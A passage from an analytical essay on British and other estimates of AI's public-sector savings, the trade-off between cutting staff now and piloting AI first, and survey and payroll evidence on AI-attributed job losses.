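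The two official accounts also differ over what officials scaled up. The parliamentary answer of 1 April described an analysis of the civil service. In Computer Weekly's account of the letter, the earlier analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police. This matters because a tax office and a hospital ward do different work, and in the second version officials at least looked at health and policing before extrapolating. The 2026 framework gives that version some support, with separate figures from previous analysis of £13.6 billion for health, £7.5 billion for education and £2.6 billion for the police.

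The other two parts of the £45 billion need different evidence. Moving a service online saves money only if the work behind the website changes too. DSIT's own review found that people can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several old systems. The Government Digital Service has since estimated that putting all government services fully online would save £1.5 billion, even if 90% of users switched. That is much less than £4 billion, though the earlier figure may cover more of the public sector.

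Fraud prevention saves money most directly, because the government keeps the money when it correctly refuses a payment. But automatic checks also stop some payments to people who are entitled to them. A department that claims this saving should therefore count its wrongful refusals and subtract the cost of correcting them.

### Estimates made by asking a language model

The best-known rival to the government's estimate came from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. *The potential impact of AI on the public sector workforce* claimed that AI could partly automate more than 40% of the tasks public-sector workers do. The institute's researchers started from O*NET, an American government database that divides occupations into some 20,000 tasks. Asking experts about every task would have taken too long, so they had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT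 at the time, judge which ones AI could help with. They then estimated how much time this would save, how quickly the public sector could introduce AI and what it would cost.

The institute went further than the government by subtracting costs. The weak point is the step from tasks to time saved. Suppose the 40% of tasks take up 40% of the working week. If AI saves a quarter of the time on each of them, the saving is 10% of the wage bill, or £24 billion. If it saves half, the saving is £48 billion. The phrase "partly automate over 40%" fits both cases, so it can't support a sum of money by itself. American task lists are also an imperfect guide to the work of a British council officer.

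The Government Digital Service now uses a similar method on British data. It had a language model read 200,000 civil-service job descriptions, pick out more than 1.5 million tasks and score how far current AI tools could automate or assist each one. It estimated that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year. The framework equates £1.1 billion of this with 5.3% of salary spending. That implies a salary bill of about £21 billion, so the full £6.3 billion would be about 30% of salary spending.

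Copilot users reported saving 6%, so the 30% estimate is five times as large as the trial result. Both figures could be right, because the trial tested one assistant and the estimate assumes that every department uses AI wherever it might help. But nobody has yet observed a department saving 30%. The framework also equates £5.2 billion in productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, which can't be right because it would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. At £25 an hour, £5.2 billion would equal 208 million hours.

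A language model's scores take little effort to produce, and the Government Digital Service has published its method so that departments can repeat the exercise. The scores are useful for choosing where to run a trial, but they can't replace it, because a job description lists what an employer wanted from a recruit and leaves out how long each task takes.

An earlier official model, which the news organisation POLITICO obtained through freedom-of-information requests, sorted civil servants' work into routine and other tasks. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, the model put routine work at 62% of the job for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, 48% for executive officers and zero for senior civil servants. The zero could underestimate how much of senior civil servants' work AI can do, because today's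 AI can draft a briefing or analyse a policy option, and neither task is routine.

These estimates can become widely accepted without anyone rechecking them. The British government's AI plan said that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. When an MP asked for the evidence, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the number came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's own newer estimate is £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, and Narayan called these estimates "hugely uncertain". The old and new figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if a policy needs a gain of £400 billion to be worthwhile, the government's central estimate is now less than a third of what it needs.

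### How much of the saving is cash

In the answer of 1 April 2025, ministers told Parliament that a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion would be cashable, but gave no percentage. They also said that achieving it would take substantial investment, which they were still working out.

The 2026 framework is more precise, at least for the civil service. Only £1.1 billion of the £6.3 billion, about 17%, is cost reductions, and the rest is the value of time freed for other work. Under the guidance, officials value saved time at average salaries and treat it as a reduction in staff only "in extreme cases", such as a chatbot that lets a department close a call centre. So by the government's own method, most of the money in a typical business case is saved time converted into pounds.

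If the same 17% applied to the £36 billion, about £6 billion would be cash. Adding the full £4 billion and £6 billion from the other two parts gives about £16 billion, roughly a third of the £45 billion headline. This is a rough guess, since hospitals and schools may differ from ministries, but it is more useful to a finance minister than the headline figure.

The cost of achieving the £16 billion saving also has to be subtracted from it. DSIT found that the public sector spends about £26 billion a year on technology, around 30% less than comparable organisations. Matching them would take about £11 billion more each year, which would leave a saving of £5 billion. Some of that extra spending would pay for security and repairs that the government needs anyway, so not all of it should count as a cost of AI. But a saving of £5 billion would justify very different decisions about staff and taxes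 than a saving of £16 billion.

A calculation in the framework shows how the costs are left out. A service handles 100,000 transactions a year, at 25p each online, £4 by phone and £8 by post. If 10,000 phone users and 10,000 postal users move online, the service saves £3.75 per phone user and £7.75 per postal user, or £115,000 a year.

The £4 and £8 are average costs that include staff. When a caller uses the online service instead, the person who would have answered is still on the payroll, so the £115,000 appears in the accounts only after managers have cut about three posts. The cost per transaction also excludes the cost of building the new online service. An official has to subtract that cost elsewhere in the business case, but a minister quoting the £115,000 might not subtract it.

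The Treasury was careful with the £45 billion estimate. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether it was in the government's spring budget statement or the official economic forecasts, Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, did not say. He called it a long-term potential benefit and said such judgements were for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that makes the forecasts (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). The government then left the sum out of its June 2025 spending review. Asked why, the Treasury minister Darren Jones also described it as a "long-term estimate" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Departments must instead find savings of at least 5% by 2028–29, under plans they agreed individually.

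This was sensible, because a government should not spend a saving in advance if it doesn't know when the saving will come or what it will cost. The Dutch cabinet, by contrast, has set amounts and dates for its job cuts before publishing its plans for AI savings. British ministers were less careful in their speeches than in their budgets, and the MPs' criticism applies mostly to the speeches. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) listed "hype" among the barriers to digital government and gave the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as its example. The committee argued that such projections demoralise civil servants and teach them that optimism is rewarded more than honesty.

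Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, had been more generous, telling the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She said some savings are easy and large, but many others would take a year and a half of investment to gain 1%, using people who could be doing something more valuable. She didn't expect anyone ever to announce that the government had reached £45 billion.

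At present nobody could check such an announcement. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government told the committee its financial systems can't produce annual figures for what departments spend on digital projects. Without those figures, it can't calculate a net saving.

### Could newer AI change the arithmetic?

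People who expect much larger savings can reasonably object that the British trials tested the assistants of late 2024, and that the time horizons of public models have grown many times over since then. An office assistant that drafts paragraphs is a poor guide to an agent that can work through a case by itself. Using the 26 minutes as an upper limit is therefore a mistake, like citing a chatbot's old errors as evidence about current models.

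METR's follow-up supports the reply. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its developer trial with newer tools, some of the original developers and a group of new recruits. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took the original developers about 18% less time with AI, compared with 19% more a year earlier. The recruits saved about 4% of their time. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. However, METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A clean trial is also harder to run once people depend on the tool, because it is difficult to find a comparison group willing to work without it.

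Better systems might also change the later steps. Saving staff 26 minutes a day across a department leaves every post in place, but an agent that handles a whole queue of work would let managers close or redeploy a team. The 2026 framework includes some existing examples from customer service. Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, brought in an AI system that cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and waiting times from 24 hours to less than a minute. Its advisers moved from the contact centre to face-to-face work. The contact centre's budget shrank, but the charity saved the advisers' salaries only if it would otherwise have hired other people to do that face-to-face work.

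Two councils also report large effects. In Telford and Wrekin, calls fell by 35% after the council introduced a 24-hour chatbot. In Derby, an AI phone system handles 45% of calls. The Government Digital Service thinks automating customer service could be worth up to £1 billion a year across government. To judge the councils' results, an assessor would need to know how many people got the help they needed. "Handling" a call can mean solving the problem or passing the caller to one of the more than 40 departments the Derby system can reach, and calls can also fall because people give up.

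Some obstacles will remain even if AI systems improve quickly. DSIT estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems in 2024 were legacy technology, roughly meaning too old to update or support properly. A capable agent might get around part of this by typing Pension Credit forms into the old systems, as a caseworker does. If a vendor promises that, the agency can ask to see it done on its own systems. Ordinary digital services, such as the police photo service, and better design also save money, which is why Richard Pope, a former civil servant, warned the MPs against treating AI as the only source of savings.

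Saving time on work can also create more of it. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government, a think tank, expects new demand, and perhaps new layers of management, to take up some of the time AI frees.

A ministry that believes newer agents would do much better than Copilot did can test this within months. It could give a current system to randomly chosen offices, leave similar offices unchanged, and compare the number of correct decisions, waiting times and total cost, including the AI bill. British ministers plan to cut the civil service's operating costs by 15% by the end of the decade, so there is time to run such a trial before the full cut takes effect.

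## Compare acting now with waiting

A government that is fairly sure AI will be able to do a job still has to decide when to act on that belief. If an agency dismisses its staff in 2026 and the system doesn't work until 2029, it has neither staff nor a working system for three years. If it keeps the staff until 2029 but the system was ready in 2026, it pays them for three years to do work the system could have done. Anyone who says the agency must cut staff now is claiming that cutting too early is less risky than cutting too late, and a high chance that AI will be capable doesn't prove that.

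### The value of waiting

The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Adaptive Investment Management* gives an example of why waiting can be worth money. A project costs $3 million to build and $2 million a year to run. It earns $2.5 million in its first year and then, with equal chances, either $4 million or $1 million a year for three years. On average it earns $10 million and costs $11 million, so a planner who has to decide today should reject it. With the same figures, a planner who can wait a year, see which revenue is coming, and build only in the good case makes $3 million half the time and loses nothing otherwise, an average gain of $1.5 million.

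Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about nature, such as whether to build on wild land that can't be restored afterward. The OECD defines their version as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and people can learn more by waiting. It therefore gives an agency no reason to wait if the agency can easily undo the decision or will know no more in two years than it does now.

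Waiting also means giving up whatever the agency would have gained in the meantime. People who favour delay tend to leave this out, just as people who favour speed leave out the option value of waiting.

### How hard it is to reverse a job cut

A job cut is easier to undo than a dam because an agency can rehire people, but rehiring can be expensive. *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) describes a survey by SHL, which sells tests to recruiters. Of the Americans who answered, 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. About half of these people wanted a substantial pay rise first, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security.

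The 19.1% figure can't be right for American workers as a whole. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1% would be some 30 million people, yet employers cited AI for only about 176,000 announced job cuts between January 2025 and October 2026. Bussewitz (2026) is more cautious, writing in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* that it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

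Hong also reports a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, in which 32% of hiring managers whose organisations had cut posts because of AI said they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. Robert Half makes money when companies hire, and 39% of those managers gave growing demand as a reason, which doesn't mean that AI had failed. Rehiring can also be cheap for the employer. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to reverse half of their AI layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower wages. An assessor therefore needs an estimate of rehiring costs for the particular organisation.

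### A worked example

A hypothetical agency can cut 1,500 posts now, which would save €120 million a year, or first run a two-year pilot costing €20 million. Real governments, such as the Dutch one, face the same choice. The example counts costs and savings over ten years without discounting, and assumes that after two years everyone will know whether AI can do the work of the cut posts.

| | AI fills the gap | AI does not fill the gap |
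|---|---|---|
| Cut now | Ten years' savings of €1,200m, less €120m of early disruption: **+€1,080m** | Two years' savings of €240m, less €300m of service failures and €90m of rehiring: **−€150m** |
| Pilot first | Eight years' savings of €960m, less €20m for the pilot: **+€940m** | The cost of the pilot: **−€20m** |

The pilot row includes no disruption because the agency would cut posts only once the system was working.

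If AI fills the gap, cutting now is better by €140 million. If it doesn't, piloting first is better by €130 million. The break-even probability, the chance of success above which acting now is worth more than waiting, is the *p* at which these balance:

*p* × 140 = (1 − *p*) × 130, so *p* = 130 ÷ 270, or about 48%.

A minister could make the cut look much safer by comparing it with doing nothing. Cutting now beats doing nothing if the chance of success is above 150 ÷ 1,230, or about 12%. A fair comparison includes the pilot, which raises the required chance to 48%.

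### Multiplying the premises

AI fills the gap only if the premises about capability, adoption and result all hold. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that AI will be capable. If it is, they see a 60% chance that the agency will have it working in time, and if it is working in time, a 70% chance that the savings will follow. The chance that all three premises hold is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, or about 38%.

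At that probability, cutting now is worth 0.378 × 1,080 − 0.622 × 150 = €315 million on average. Piloting first is worth 0.378 × 940 − 0.622 × 20 = €343 million, so the agency should wait, although an official who considered only the 90% figure would have cut the posts immediately.

Fit and timing don't need probabilities here, because fit depends on which options the agency compares, and the calculation is the test of timing. If the agency would rather use the freed time to shorten its queue, that option needs its own row.

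Each chance should assume that the earlier premises hold. Suppose the officials had asked for the overall chances of adoption (0.9 × 0.6 = 54%) and of the result (38%) instead. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.54 × 0.38 gives about 18%, which is too low because that product counts the doubt about capability three times and the doubt about adoption twice. A critic can also make any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, but the true chance is higher if most of them would succeed or fail together.

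### How far to trust the answer

These probabilities are guesses, and their product looks more precise than it is. The chance of success would be 24% if each were ten points lower and 56% if each were ten points higher. The break-even lies between the two, so the calculation doesn't settle the matter.

A more useful question is which assumptions would change the decision. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses an imaginary £2 million investment to show British officials how to find them. The investment would stop being worthwhile at a cost of £2.58 million, which is its "switching value". A break-even probability is a switching value for the chance of success. The table changes one assumption in the example at a time.

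| Change to the example | Break-even probability | Better choice at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | Pilot first |
| Rehiring costs €45m instead of €90m | 38% | A tie |
| Service failures cost €450m instead of €300m | 67% | Pilot first |
| The pilot takes one year instead of two | 87% | Pilot first |
| The pilot takes four years | 25% | Cut now |
| Cutting after the pilot still causes €120m of disruption | 33% | Cut now |

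Discounting at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% a year makes almost no difference, and the break-even is still about 48%. The length of the pilot matters far more, so an agency that wants to wait should focus on learning faster. Rehiring costs matter too, and a personnel department can estimate them better than anyone can estimate what AI will do in 2028.

### What makes a pilot worth running

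Delay alone has no benefit in this example. If the agency put off the cut for two years without running a pilot, it would lose two years' savings and face the same disruption and risk of failure. The average value would be €224 million, compared with €315 million from cutting now.

A careless pilot may not justify the delay. If it rejects one in ten systems that would work and approves one in five that wouldn't, piloting first is worth about €288 million, and the agency would do better to cut now. Ministers who announce a pilot to postpone an argument or display a success don't get the benefit of waiting.

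Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, argues that rapid progress in AI can be a reason to wait. In Tewari's model, the benefit from AI depends on how good AI is and how well the organisation can use it. An organisation that installs a system today captures only a fraction of later improvements unless it pays to install again. Suppose AI's quality is 1 today and the organisation expects it to reach 1.8. If the installed system captures 0.2 of that improvement, it will perform at 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16.

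Installation costs 2 in the model's units. Installing that system now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot is worth 0.117. If the expected quality rises to 2.4, installing now is worth 0.016 and the pilot 0.726, so faster progress increases the pilot's lead over installing now. However, if the system can absorb 80% of later improvements, installing it now is the best option at an expected quality of 1.8, with a value of 0.358. Acting now also makes sense if today's system already saves a lot, if the organisation learns most from real use, or if competitors would take its customers while it waited.

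Tewari, who works for an investment firm that backs AI companies, says the numbers are illustrations, and the argument does not depend on them. A pilot is worth its cost only if the organisation learns something that makes the later decision more valuable and still applies when the model changes. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year pilot. Even at the older seven-month rate, they would grow about elevenfold. The agency would then be buying a very different system from the one it tested at the start. It would still be useful to have learned which files are missing, which claims need a person and how to count errors, but not the quirks of one chatbot.

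### Cutting in stages

An agency could also cut only some of the 1,500 posts now. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), Britain's official guide to weighing policy options, lists a pilot, a phased rollout and a rapid one among the possibilities officials might compare. In the example, a staged cut is never the best choice if every cost and saving, including the pilot's, shrinks in proportion to the number of posts. Cutting 500 posts now and holding back 1,000 until the pilot ends is worth one-third of €315 million plus two-thirds of €343 million, or about €334 million. Any other split also falls between the two totals.

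A staged cut is the best option if the posts cut first are the cheapest to lose. Suppose that losing 500 particular posts, perhaps ones that are already vacant, would cause only €40 million of service failures instead of a proportional €100 million. The other 1,000 posts would account for the remaining €260 million. Cutting the 500 now is worth €142 million on average, against €114 million if those cuts wait for the pilot. Cutting the 500 now and leaving the other 1,000 until after the pilot is worth €371 million, more than either cutting all 1,500 now or delaying the whole decision. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some standard conclusions about option value change when people can choose how far to go instead of all or nothing.

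A minister who proposes cutting posts in stages should be able to explain why some posts go first. If the only reason is that their holders are retiring, the agency may lose its most experienced people first.

### Triggers and adaptive pathways

An agency that waits needs to know what it is waiting for. Water engineers have worked on this problem because they build defences that last a century without knowing how fast the sea will rise. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues proposed that planners commit to short-term actions and agree in advance on a framework for later ones. Planners draw several possible sequences of actions, called pathways, and estimate when each action would stop being good enough. From that date, they subtract the time needed to prepare the next action and put it in place, which gives the latest date for deciding on it.

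To know when that date is near, planners watch certain measurements and set a trigger, an event that starts or stops the next stage. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, developed such a system for the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and drought. They wanted triggers that were measurable, came early enough to act on, rarely gave false or missed alarms, convinced decision-makers, and were connected to an institution able to respond.

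A badly written trigger for the invented agency would be: "We will reduce staff once AI is mature enough to handle routine claims." Nobody can measure "mature enough". The sentence also has no date, doesn't name anyone to make the judgment, and leaves open what happens if AI never gets there. A well-written one is longer:

> Every quarter, the national audit office will check 2,000 randomly chosen decisions from the pilot offices and 2,000 from similar offices without the system. The agency will close 500 posts within a year if, in two consecutive quarters before July 2028, the pilot offices' error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points higher than the other offices' and their full cost per claim is at least 15% lower. Otherwise it will keep the posts and end the pilot.

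The margin of 1.5 points allows for chance. If both groups of offices really made errors in 5% of decisions, the pilot offices would fail about half the time under a rule that they must do no worse. With the margin, they would fail by chance in only one or two checks out of a hundred. The auditors have no stake in the system, so opponents of the cuts are more likely to believe the figures. The trigger also works in both directions, which makes it harder for the agency to keep an unsuccessful pilot running indefinitely.

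Planners can also watch developments outside their own organisation. Haasnoot and colleagues found that these often give an earlier signal, while measurements of a policy's own performance may be more convincing. The agency could start preparing based on METR's time horizons and make cuts based on its own error rates. When the Delta Programme saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its plans assumed, it ordered more research before changing what it built. AI companies also use triggers, in "if-then commitments" to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated capability.

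### When acting early is right

Waiting is sometimes the irreversible choice. The Thames Barrier protects London from tidal floods, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* concludes that an upgraded or new barrier must be working by 2070. In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for choosing one from 2050 to 2040 because planning and approval take so long. It also brought forward the deadline for raising upstream defences by 15 years, to 2050.

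The Environment Agency acted early without committing to a design. It found that the costs and benefits of the possible barriers were now much closer than it had thought, so it kept every option open and will reassess them by 2030. Meanwhile, it checks population, buildings, wildlife habitat and the condition of the defences every five years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

An argument from future AI can have the same structure. If an agency needs four years to digitise its paper files and wants an AI system by 2031, it has to start in 2027, before anyone knows which system will be best. Digital files would be useful with almost any system, and caseworkers could use them even if AI fell short of expectations. A government can also justify preparing for an unlikely but serious harm. If preparation costs €10 million and would prevent an irreversible loss of €500 million, it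 breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2%.

But anyone can produce a low break-even probability by imagining a large enough loss. An assessor should therefore apply Hansson's tests, asking whether the preparation might cause a comparable harm and whether the loss would occur even with it. Regulators also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

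### Who bears the loss if the forecast fails

The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, but not all of them affect the agency making the decision. HM Treasury tells officials to consider who benefits from a proposal and who bears its costs, and to separate costs to society from costs to the public purse.

Suppose the €300 million cost of service failures falls on claimants who wait months for money or wrongly get none, and on the charities that help them. If the agency cuts now and AI fails, it saves €240 million over two years and spends €90 million on rehiring, so its own accounts show a net gain of €150 million. If it runs the pilot and AI fails, it loses €20 million. Cutting now also looks better in its accounts if AI succeeds, so an agency that considers only its own budget has no reason to run the pilot, whatever the probability that AI succeeds.

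The dismissed staff lose too, and the example leaves them out. If Forrester is right that employers will often refill posts at lower wages, some of what employers save will be a loss to workers.

Investors seem to have noticed a similar division in companies. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines American companies before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI rose in value on the stock market, but they also had to pay more to borrow, by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Shareholders keep the gains if a company restructures successfully, while lenders receive the same interest however well it goes and may lose money if it goes badly.

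A finance ministry could correct the agency's incentive by making the agency pay for service failures out of its own budget, for example through automatic compensation for late and wrong decisions. If the payments matched the claimants' losses, the agency would bear the full €150 million cost of a failed cut and would have as much reason as the public to run the pilot.

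## Apply the test to jobs

Companies face the same choice between cutting now and waiting, and many have cut before AI could do the work. Politicians and campaigners also use the expectation that AI will replace workers, and they use it to defend quite different decisions:

- In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, said the company would slow or stop hiring for back-office jobs, because he expected AI and automation to replace about 7,800 of them within five years.
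- In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, expanded a training scheme that aims to teach 10 million workers to use AI by 2030.
- In January 2016 Barack Obama told Congress that technology now replaces any job "where work can be automated". In the same speech he called for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one.
- Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020, promised every adult $1,000 a month. He said technology put one in three American workers at risk of losing their jobs within 12 years.
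- In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. His staff got the number by having ChatGPT judge job descriptions.
- In January 2026 Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said at Davos that AI made it hard to see why a country would need large-scale immigration, except of people with rare skills.

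Geoffrey Hinton applied the same argument to trainees in his advice about radiologists. All these speakers used a prediction about machines to justify a decision about people. But even if employers adopt the machines and cut jobs, mass unemployment follows only if the people who lose those jobs can't find others. Forecasts about jobs often leave this step out.

### How 47% of jobs came to be "at risk"

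In the best-known estimate in this debate, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of American jobs were at risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers in Oxford, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They took ratings from the O*NET database for nine things machines were then bad at, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, on the 70 occupations and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 70%.

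So 47% is the share of American workers whose occupations scored above 70%, and an occupation that scored 69% didn't count at all. Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could take over these jobs "perhaps over the next decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. But people soon quoted their figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years. In 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, used the same approach to suggest that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk.

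In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn recalculated the risk for the OECD by looking at tasks instead of occupations, using a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but 76% of the clerks in the survey worked in groups or dealt with people face to face. Using the same 70% threshold, they found that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk. A later OECD study of 32 countries found that 14% were.

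Both OECD studies relied on Frey and Osborne's original judgments about what machines could do, so their lower estimates did not come from a better forecast of AI. Some of those judgments are now out of date. Frey and Osborne gave application developers about a 4% chance of automation, but programming is now one of the things AI does best. The task-based studies improved on the 47% estimate by showing how much of a job can remain after a machine takes over part of it.

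About 144 million Americans had jobs in 2013, when unemployment was above 7%. More than 160 million have jobs now, and unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures are strong evidence against the popular version of the forecast, though its twenty-year period doesn't end until 2033. They don't refute the paper, because employers can choose not to automate a job that could be automated, and people who lose one job can find another.

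In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2020), the Hungarian sociologist Lilla Vicsek applied the sociology of expectations to the experts in this debate. She found that the dominant positions treat technology as the driver of change, go to opposite extremes and obscure uncertainty. The argument over whether 47% or 9% of jobs will disappear, for example, leaves out what employers and governments decide to do. She recommended backcasting, or starting from a future people want and working back to the steps that would lead there. Vicsek compared simplified types of position, so her study can't show how many experts held each one.

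Some people still take extreme positions. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". But some economists now hold positions that don't fit Vicsek's description. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, and equally confident that it will push many people through unpleasant changes of job and pay. He expects this to take "years and probably decades".

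### Cuts made for AI that does not work yet

The strongest evidence that employers act on expectations is the Return on AI Institute's survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, published in early 2026. More than 600 said they had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. Another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

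Some accounts of the survey overstate its findings. The institute's press release, in HRTech Cube's *Study*, gives the share that "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation as nearly 90%, which appears to be the sum of the 60% who cut jobs and the 29% who slowed hiring. According to the institute's report, quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, anticipatory cuts are also thirty times as common as cuts from real use. This ratio compares anticipatory cuts of any size, including planned ones, with only the large cuts from real use, so the true ratio must be smaller.

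Other surveys give very different numbers, so a speaker can find surveys to support a wide range of figures. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% of the heads of large American companies planned to cut jobs because of AI that year, while 55% expected AI to make them hire more. Tom's Hardware's *Survey reveals that 99% of CEOs now expect AI-driven layoffs* reports that nearly all CEOs surveyed expected at least some cuts within two years.

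The most useful survey asked about expectations one year and outcomes the next. In 2025, 32% of the people McKinsey surveyed expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported a reduction and 39% expected one in the following year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). If respondents overestimate by the same proportion again, the figure will be about 17%. The two samples may not contain the same people, and AI has improved since, so 17% is only a starting point, though a better one than 39%.

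### Do employers mean it when they blame AI?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, 28% of the total and more than 16 times October's number. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, puts AI cuts for the year so far at 142,393, up 160% from the same months of 2025. Americans lose about 1.7 million jobs to layoffs in an ordinary month, so the year's AI cuts equal less than 1% of all layoffs over the same months.

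Announced job cuts of every kind fell by 41% over the same period, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025. Without government, the fall was about 23%. People who doubt that AI is costing jobs may quote only the 41% figure.

The reasons employers give are also unreliable. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, reported by the business association NJBIA, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. Critics call this "AI washing". According to Tom's Hardware, Forrester found that companies announcing AI layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to do the work. An announcement that names AI is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the cut.

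The announcements can also leave out AI's effects. Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI, and hundreds of people lost work, but their job losses didn't appear as layoffs in the bank's own books, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). A company also doesn't have to announce anything when it stops hiring.

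Some November announcements were plainly about the future. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation. The plan has a date and a number, so anyone can check it. But much of the work is in factories, where companies have been automating for decades, so the plan is weak evidence about whether AI will replace office staff.

Companies that cut jobs early have not clearly benefited. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, and they did not get higher returns than the rest. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026), whose team analysed millions of employees' reviews of their employers, found that layoffs attributed to AI make the remaining staff more negative about the technology and offset the expected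 gains. Neither study randomly assigned companies to make cuts, so companies already in difficulty may have been more likely to make them, which could explain part of both findings.

### What payroll records show about young workers

Payroll records don't depend on what employers say about their motives. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (89 ÷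 110 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in the data for July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for all workers, so the three economists see no sign of widespread job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys and when they account for education. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies. It is also concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, which high interest rates would not explain. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody knows how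 much.

Even if AI did cause the gap, a manager may have stopped hiring junior programmers because AI writes the code or because she expects it to next year, and the two reasons look identical in payroll data. If the executives' survey is even partly accurate, expectations explain a good part of the fall in hiring, and Amodei's forecast would be performative, helping to cause the loss of entry-level jobs it described. To tell the two reasons apart, researchers would have to follow companies that froze hiring and see whether they kept up their output without hiring again.

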